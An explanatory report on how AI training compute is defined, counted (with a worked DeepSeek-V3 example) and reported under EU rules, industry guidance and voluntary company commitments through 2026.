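# Reporting of training compute by AI developers and cloud providers

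## What is training compute, and why would anyone want it reported?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers treat it as the standard measure of a training project's size. Since 2023, regulators have also used it to single out models, both in a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and in the European Union's AI Act. Researchers have proposed that developers, and the companies that rent chips to them, report the amount to an authority. Most current figures are estimates by outsiders, based on indirect evidence.

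### Training, inference and the FLOP

The models behind today's chatbots are very large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process of setting them. A computer runs a piece of data through the model, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text, images or code. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, the developer refines the model with curated examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching a goal. Using the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference.

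Training a model consists of additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number performed during its training. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's speed equivalent to the speedometer reading.

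A single inference takes far less compute than a training run, but popular products run billions of inferences. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, by contrast, split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The training compute usually quoted for a named model is therefore only part of the compute its developer used.

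Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of training runs, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 24 times as much and the most of any training run it knows of. It also estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, enough to keep 100,000 of those chips busy for a little over 100 days. Training compute for the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

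Both figures are outside estimates. The one for GPT-4 is based on what outsiders could learn about the hardware and the length of the run, and Epoch AI labels it "low-precision". The one for Grok 4 is based on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. For language models whose developers disclose too little even for that, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. On models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2. It gives no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Outside these estimates, there is only guesswork. In a comment under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, a reader estimated about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos by assuming a power supply, the number of chips it could run, a three-month run and 40% utilisation (the share of the chips' top speed that the run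 achieves). The calculation is reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

### From chip designer to developer

A training run depends on a long supply chain that starts with chip designers. The largest is Nvidia, whose chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Others include Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of them send their designs to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei is the main exception. It uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls cut it off from TSMC.

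Manufacturers typically build the finished chip into an accelerator, and server makers then build accelerators into servers that fit data-center racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy think tank IAPS. A data-center operator houses, powers and cools the servers. An operator that rents out the capacity is a cloud provider. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The developer is last in the chain and trains the model.

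One company can play several of these roles. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centers, rents capacity to others and trains models at Google DeepMind. Nvidia designs chips and has also trained a model, Nemotron-4 340B, using more than 10^25 FLOP. SpaceX, whose AI arm trains Grok, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so Google is both a provider and a customer in the same market. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud provider CoreWeave.

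Who owns the chips affects whether a developer's report could be checked against another company's records. When Anthropic trains on rented chips, the cloud provider has at least a billing record of the job, measured in chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour). No outside supplier has such a record when Google trains on its own chips in its own buildings.

### What a report would be for

One reason to want training compute reported is that it can give governments early notice of powerful new models. A government that waits for the launch announcement learns about a model when the public does. Sastry and colleagues describe this as the US government's normal position before the executive order of October 2023. A developer has to secure chips before it can start training, and it can estimate the total compute in advance, so it can report the figure to a regulator before the model exists.

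Another reason is that regulators need to know whom their rules cover. When legal duties begin at a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, someone has to establish which models exceed it, and public information doesn't always settle this. In a search from around mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believed to be below but could not confidently rule out.

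Forecasters also want training compute reported. Because compute has followed a fairly steady trend, they can project how many developers will reach a given scale and when. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the trend holds, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These projections help governments decide how many staff a regulator needs, but they are extrapolated from estimates, and reported figures would make them more reliable.

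Reporting could also help after something goes wrong. Sastry and colleagues imagine officials tracing harmful output to a particular model and asking the compute provider to shut it down, much as authorities take down the servers of an illegal website. This seems the weakest argument for reporting training compute specifically. Officials would need a record of which customer runs which model and where. A FLOP total from months earlier would add little to that record, and nothing if somebody had copied the weights to another machine.

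Environmental accounting is more straightforward. To estimate the electricity used to train Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies the 246 million chip-hours by the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, adds allowances for other equipment and cooling, and adjusts for chips drawing about three quarters of their maximum during training. This gives 310 gigawatt-hours, which Epoch AI converts into about 750 million litres of water and 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. All of these results depend on the chip-hours figure, which is based on xAI's vague statements. A report of chip-hours and measured electricity would be more useful for environmental accounting than a report in FLOP.

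### Who would receive it

Reporting can mean publishing a figure or giving it to a government in confidence. Anyone can use a published figure, including climate researchers, forecasters and the developer's competitors. For early notice and for applying thresholds, the government is the recipient that matters. Confidential reporting still carries risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding reports from all the leading developers would be a uniquely attractive target for spies, and that an official who moved to a rival firm could take valuable knowledge with them.

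Finally, companies could report exact figures to a trusted third party, such as an auditor or a research institute under a duty of secrecy. The third party could then publish only an industry total, or say only whether a given model passed a threshold. This protects trade secrets better than publishing the figures does, but it gives the authorities no early warning unless the third party is allowed to alert them.

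### Why compute and not something else

Sastry and colleagues make the case for regulators to ask about compute rather than training data, algorithms or staff, and most later work builds on it. They list four properties of compute that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack. Compute is *detectable*, because large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that draw tens of megawatts. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them, while nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. And its *supply chain is concentrated* in a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML.

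It also helps that the relevant hardware is a small part of all computing. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that contributed to the paper, reports an estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. A reporting duty limited to these chips would not cover phones, game consoles or small university clusters.

The four properties do not all support reporting equally. Excludability matters mainly for enforcement, since a supplier that can cut off a customer can also set conditions. The limits of detectability are the best argument for reports, because satellite images can reveal a large data center but not what is running inside it, and most large data centers mainly house general-purpose machines. Reports depend most on quantifiability, which Sastry and colleagues argue for mainly on the basis of hardware. Chips can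 be counted by taking inventory, but counting the operations in one training run requires decisions about what to include, and they acknowledge that the methods for it were not yet fully standardised in 2024.

### Does compute still track capability?

People care about training compute mainly because it is connected with what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws. By training many models of different sizes, researchers found that a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together. Scaling laws are much worse at predicting particular skills, some of which seem to appear suddenly. Still, for most of the past decade, using more compute was likely to produce a better model.

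The link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that still recommends using compute. One long-standing cause is the steady improvement of algorithms, which lets developers train a better model with 10^25 FLOP now than they could in 2023.

A newer cause is the move towards reinforcement learning in post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until recently most developers used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From about September 2024, new techniques for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million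 of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate from limited data. Developers have behaved as if post-training does bring large gains. For example, Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

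Reinforcement learning is still training, so a complete report would count all of its operations. The shift toward reinforcement learning only changes how much capability each operation adds. The training total excludes inference, the compute a model uses to answer questions, even though a reasoning model can get better answers by computing for longer.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, as GPT-5 shows. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times more compute than the one before, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, so a regulator that ranked the two models' capability by training FLOP would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and thinks that OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including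 experiments, was likely higher. It also expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

Defenders of compute mostly concede this and propose a more limited use for the number. Pistillo and colleagues think a threshold should work as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, then judge how dangerous those are through closer examination. They call compute the best proxy available before a model is in use, because an outsider can verify it and because it tracks cost, which keeps the burden on companies with a great deal of money.

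This reply is persuasive up to a point. When a filter catches a harmless model, a company that could afford a very expensive training run has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a model that should be caught is more serious. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were likely trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, could be dangerous at a far smaller scale. A threshold low enough to catch such models would also catch many ordinary ones, so such models need a different test.

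The right threshold also depends on which models a regulator wants to catch. To keep catching models of a given capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but to keep catching only the leading 10 or 20, it would have to raise the threshold, because the number of models above any fixed level of compute is growing so fast. Erben and colleagues choose to target the leading group, arguing that a fixed level of capability gets harder to follow every year.

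The objection is much weaker against reporting than against thresholds. A training run uses the same electricity whether or not the model turns out well. Developers also mostly keep private the figures needed to test whether the link between compute and capability is weakening, which is why Epoch AI had to reconstruct the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 from spending reports and general knowledge of the techniques. With a few years of reported figures, researchers could measure how fast the link is weakening.

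## How is the compute of a training run counted?

Developers and outside analysts calculate training compute rather than measure it directly. They work either from the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, or from the number of chips used, how long they ran and how fast. The two methods roughly agree for a well-documented model. But each requires facts that the other doesn't, and modern training has no obvious beginning or end, so two people working in good faith can reach totals that differ several-fold.

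### Counting from the model

For most language models, analysts use a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and it counts every time the model reads it. In one worked example from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the token count in the formula is about 10 trillion.

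The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, called the forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards from the error. This backward pass adds four operations, because it takes two calculations that are each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the inputs to each layer of the model, so that the correction can travel back to the layer before. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters, and so which way to adjust them. If a developer freezes some of the parameters, so that training leaves them unchanged, the computer can skip the second calculation for them, and Erben and colleagues count four operations for each of those.

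Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters, so a small model can take more compute than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

The formula is an approximation because it leaves out many minor operations and the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the model handles at once. The Commission offers it only for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, the developer multiplies the number of operations in one forward and backward pass by the number of passes.

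### Counting from the hardware

The other formula needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. The peak is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and sit idle when something breaks. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. One example is a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer disclosed 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

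A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits (binary digits) it uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations per second. Anyone using the hardware method therefore has to know, or guess, which format the developer used.

### Both methods on one model

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good test because its developer published nearly all the inputs. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek gives 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training and 2.664 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts". Its designers divided much of it into many small sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so that only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token.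 The model-based count uses the active ones:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too much. The mistake would matter legally because the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the correct figure and this one. It is easy to make because the Commission defines the first factor in its formula as the total number of parameters, which is correct for dense models but not for this one.

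The hardware count uses the H800's peak 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second, the same as the H100's. At that rate, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours. They performed about 3.3 × 10^24, so utilisation was about 35%.

An observer who had only the chip-hours might assume 40% utilisation and get 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the real figure. But DeepSeek ran most of the heavy calculations in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. An observer who learned this and applied the same 40% to the 8-bit peak would get a worse estimate of 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the real figure, because DeepSeek's utilisation was only about 17% of that peak. Neither peak is exactly right, because DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts of the model, such as attention (the comparison of tokens with one another), in longer formats.

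The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes an even cruder version of the hardware method. It multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak, with no allowance for utilisation, and suggests doing this for initial assessments. The result is an upper limit, which can rule out models that are far below a threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit is just under 10^25 FLOP with one of the two peak figures and nearly double that with the other.

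| How someone might count DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 40% utilisation | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 8-bit peak, 40% utilisation | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, no utilisation factor | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 8-bit peak, no utilisation factor | 1.9 × 10^25 |
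| 6 × all parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The same arithmetic helps with a dispute over whether DeepSeek told the truth. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions doubts about the company's training figures, and contrasts its 2.788 million chip-hours (the total including later stages) with the 30.84 million that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues put Llama's pre-training at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between eleven and twelve times the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and implies that Llama's utilisation was also about 35%. The gap in chip-hours therefore roughly matches the gap in operations, and DeepSeek's figures don't require implausibly efficient use of its chips. They could still be false, because a developer that understated its tokens and its chip-hours in the same proportion would pass this test.

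### Who knows which inputs

A developer knows its model's design and how many tokens it used, so it can count the operations directly. A cloud provider has to start from the chip-hours it billed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data on hardware use would probably let providers estimate a customer's compute. Without the customer's help, a provider has to guess the utilisation, the number format, and which hours went into the model. The hours may be the hardest to guess. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours excludes its earlier research and trial runs, but if DeepSeek had rented the chips, the provider would have billed for those hours together with the rest.

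Erben and colleagues want regulators to ask developers for both counts and to use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Across 23 estimates, they found that the two counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A much larger gap would be a reason to examine the counts more closely.

The proposed comparison is a useful check only when the chip-hours or the utilisation come from somebody else or from separate measurements. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the operations they counted by the operations the chips could have performed, so putting that percentage into the hardware formula returns the model-based count. Averaging the two estimates doesn't correct a wrong input either. The geometric mean of 3.3 × 10^24 and 7.6 × 10^24 is 5.0 × 10^24, which is still about 50% too high for DeepSeek-V3.

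### What belongs in the total

A reporting rule also has to specify which work beyond a single pre-training run counts as training. The Commission has explained how it interprets the EU's AI Act on this point. It starts from the broad principle that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes seven separate recommendations but gives no general principle, which leaves several questions unanswered.

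| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Exclude | Exclude |
| Generating private synthetic data | No rule | Include, even for discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | No rule | Exclude |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No rule | Exclude |
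| Several variants of one base model | Report only the best in each period | No rule |
| Number formats | Count all operations equally | Count all operations equally |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Estimates accurate to within 30% |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) date from 18 July 2025, and the Commission's website listed no later version in May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which is probably an error for 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

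**Failed runs.** Both bodies leave out experiments that the developer threw away. The Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The Commission exempts work that improved the model only through what people learned from it. The exemption is large, because experiments can use much of a developer's compute. It is also sensible, because lessons from one experiment may serve many later models, and nobody could say how to divide the compute among them.

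Compute is harder to classify when a run fails partway through. Engineers sometimes see the error jump, go back to a saved copy of the model and continue from there. The operations performed since that copy was saved changed the parameters, but those changes were discarded. The Forum's reasoning would exclude these operations from the total, while the Commission's list of exceptions doesn't mention them. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to a saved copy while training DeepSeek-V3.

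**Repeated calculations.** The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. Both bodies exclude this extra work because it saves memory without making the model better. The chips still do this work, so a developer using the hardware method must leave it out of the utilisation figure.

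Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the model's parameters, so the Commission's principle plainly covers them. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 chip-hours and teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, together under 5% of the total. For DeepSeek's later reasoning model, R1, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for post-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate many answers before training can reward the good ones. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which is two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. But if the model trains on only one answer in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in training. Erben and colleagues give an extreme case in AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13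 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues would count this kind of self-play, and the Commission probably would too, under its rule for synthetic data. However, the Commission uses that wide definition only to decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For lower thresholds, such as the one it uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

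A company that fine-tunes another company's model may count as a provider in its own right. The Commission's indicative test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. If this data is private, the Commission wants the total to include the compute used to generate it, even for samples the developer rejected. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the data is public, none of that compute counts, because a developer may not be able to tell the data apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues would instead exclude the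 compute for any synthetic data that could equally well train another model, as they would for any standard dataset. Their test depends on the nature of the data. The Commission's depends on whether the data is published, so a developer could publish its data partly to lower its total.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is often larger. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series as a teacher for DeepSeek-V3. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but the answers the teacher generates for the student would seem to count as synthetic data. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters would use about 7 × 10^21 FLOP to generate 100 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Erben and colleagues would explicitly count the operations that produce "soft labels", which are the teacher's probabilities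 for each possible next token rather than finished text.

So a student model can inherit much of the ability of a teacher that took a great deal of compute to train, while its own total stays small. This is the biggest gap in the Commission's list, and it has no clean fix. Adding the teacher's full training compute to every student's total would make dozens of small models that took little compute to train look very large.

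**Variants.** A developer may turn one base model into a chat model, a coding model and several others. Suppose the base took 10^25 FLOP and each of ten variants took another 10^24. Each variant's total is then 1.1 × 10^25. Adding the ten totals counts the base ten times and gives 1.1 × 10^26, although the developer used only 2 × 10^25. The Forum proposes reporting only the best variant in a fixed period, such as every six months, and would let the developer decide which is best. This would reduce paperwork, but it would leave out a variant that is worse overall but dangerous in one respect. When a developer merges several models into one, Erben and colleagues would count the models' shared base once and add the compute each model used separately.

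**Number formats.** Both bodies count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit or 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues support this by noting that a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than a 16-bit model trained with the same number of operations. They are less sure about designs that shrink most parameters to about one bit and replace multiplications with additions, and suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall as low as 0.16 for these. However, they base that figure on the energy the operations use rather than the number of operations, and the Commission's rule counts additions the same as other operations.

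### One run, three totals

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change a figure. A developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Half a trillion of those tokens are exercises written by an older model with 400 billion parameters. The older model generated 5 trillion tokens, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer kept the best tenth. The developer also repeats every forward pass to save memory, which takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on trial versions that it discards.

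The Forum's brief has no instruction to count the compute used to generate the exercises, so the developer could report 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. That total would fall to 7.2 × 10^24 if the developer published everything the older model wrote. A cloud provider would arrive at 1.7 × 10^25 if it could know the exact number of operations its chips had performed. None of these totals includes the training of the older model, which at 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10^25, more than all the other compute combined.

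The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends. It expects them to document their method and assumptions. If a developer reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, this margin allows a true value anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25, so the developer could follow every counting rule and still not know whether the model is above the 10^25 threshold.

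## What have AI companies voluntarily promised to report, and have they done it?

Since 2023, AI companies have signed voluntary commitments at the White House, at a summit in Seoul, and again at the White House in September 2026. These public promises aren't legally binding. They cover safety tests, security and public reports, but a developer could keep all of them without telling anyone how many FLOP it used to train a model. A few developers of smaller models publish their training compute anyway, but the developers of the largest models mostly don't.

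### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight commitments, none of which includes a compute figure.

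Two of the eight commitments are about sharing information. In commitment 2, the companies promise to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In commitment 6, they promise to publish a report on every significant new model they release, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A developer could include training compute in such a report, but the commitment doesn't require it.

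The commitments also don't clearly define which models they cover. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July version applied to models "overall more powerful" than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Neither version gives a unit for power. The September wording could cover a small company's modest new model but not a much larger model from a leading developer that already had a more powerful one.

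Measuring a model's power by its training compute would not have fixed this. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a rule that covered only models trained with more compute than any of the company's earlier models would have missed it. A fixed compute threshold would have covered both.

The companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order did not undo the commitments.

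### Britain, Seoul and the G7

Leading developers published their safety policies on 27 October 2023, a few days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Britain's Technology Secretary had asked them to do so. The government also released its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which it described as "a potential list" of safety policies for such companies. The paper includes a section on reporting, under which developers would share information about specific models with government bodies, other AI organisations and independent third parties, as the law firm Wiggin summarises it. No company had signed this list of good practice, so a developer that withheld its compute figure was not breaking a promise.

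*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, recommends a voluntary pilot in which leading developers would tell the government, before and during training, about their compute usage and the results of capability tests. The pilot would cover only new models that were especially compute-intensive or especially general. The proposal comes from researchers, though they interviewed staff at leading developers before writing it.

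Companies' record on a different British promise gives some reason for caution. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The promise was at least specific enough for a journalist to check whether companies were keeping it.

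Sixteen companies signed the next set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are mainly about how companies assess and limit severe risks, and contain little about compute.

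Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, does that work, using two of the commitments:

- Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their leading models throughout the models' lives, including "as appropriate, before and during training".
- Under commitment VII, companies publish how they carry out the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Details they can't publish should still go to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

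On this reading, a company can assess risk before training only by forecasting what the model will be able to do, because there is no model yet to test. Scaling laws connect that forecast to the expected compute, the size of the dataset and the length of the training run. A company that has honestly carried out commitment I therefore already has an expected compute figure. Under commitment VII, it can publish that figure or, if it is too sensitive to publish, give it to the government.

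Belfield lists expected compute in FLOP among eight kinds of information that companies could share before a training run. Others include the expected start and end dates, the capabilities the company expects, and the location, owner and capacity of the computing cluster. Officials could then compare the answers and ask, for example, why a company expected an unremarkable model from an enormous run.

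This is a fair reading of the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but it doesn't bind companies. Commitment VII is about how companies implement their promises, and a company could describe its risk assessment procedure at length without giving any numbers. "As appropriate" qualifies both the assessment before training and the sharing with governments, and the company decides what is appropriate. Belfield writes only of what companies "could" share. On compute, the paper concludes that commercial sensitivity must be weighed against public benefit, but doesn't say which should take priority.

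The companies' own Seoul documents also leave them plenty of discretion. Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface complained that the documents were full of phrases such as "we may decide" to share information with governments (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*).

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened an online platform to make companies' reports under the G7's Hiroshima process easier to compare. That process had produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed to file reports by 15 April 2025. Filing is voluntary, but every company that files answers the same questions, and the answers are public. Hersey describes the form as covering the effects of AI models on copyright, data and privacy, but doesn't mention compute. A shared form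 would suit a compute figure well because readers could see which companies hadn't given one.

### The Accord of September 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, links the order to the models' cybersecurity risks and mentions no compute figure. If the reviewers do ask for one, it will come too late to serve as early notice, because the developer will already have trained the model.

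On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on one page. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and stop them from gaining access to systems they shouldn't reach.
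2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

None of the four layers includes a compute figure. In Crowell & Moring's account, companies report only to their own boards, so the Accord offers less public reporting than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised a public report on each major release.

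Two of its provisions could still help with compute reporting. An external auditor already working inside a company could compare the company's reported total with its records. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and could settle on one way of counting compute. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Belfield argues that companies avoid this problem if they publish sensitive information or give it to a government, rather than sharing it privately among a few competitors. The companies could therefore agree on a counting method together, but each should publish its figures or give them to a government.

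### Did companies keep the promises they made?

Wang and colleagues did the first comprehensive check of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on them. Two researchers independently judged each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed and settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

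The average score was 53.3%, although Wang and colleagues give 52% and 54% in the abstracts of other versions. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3%.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% according to the abstract and 22.9% according to the results section. The difference is due to one company, Palantir. The text lists it among the companies with no points, but the table of scores gives it full marks. The error is small, but each score depends on how somebody interpreted a few web pages.

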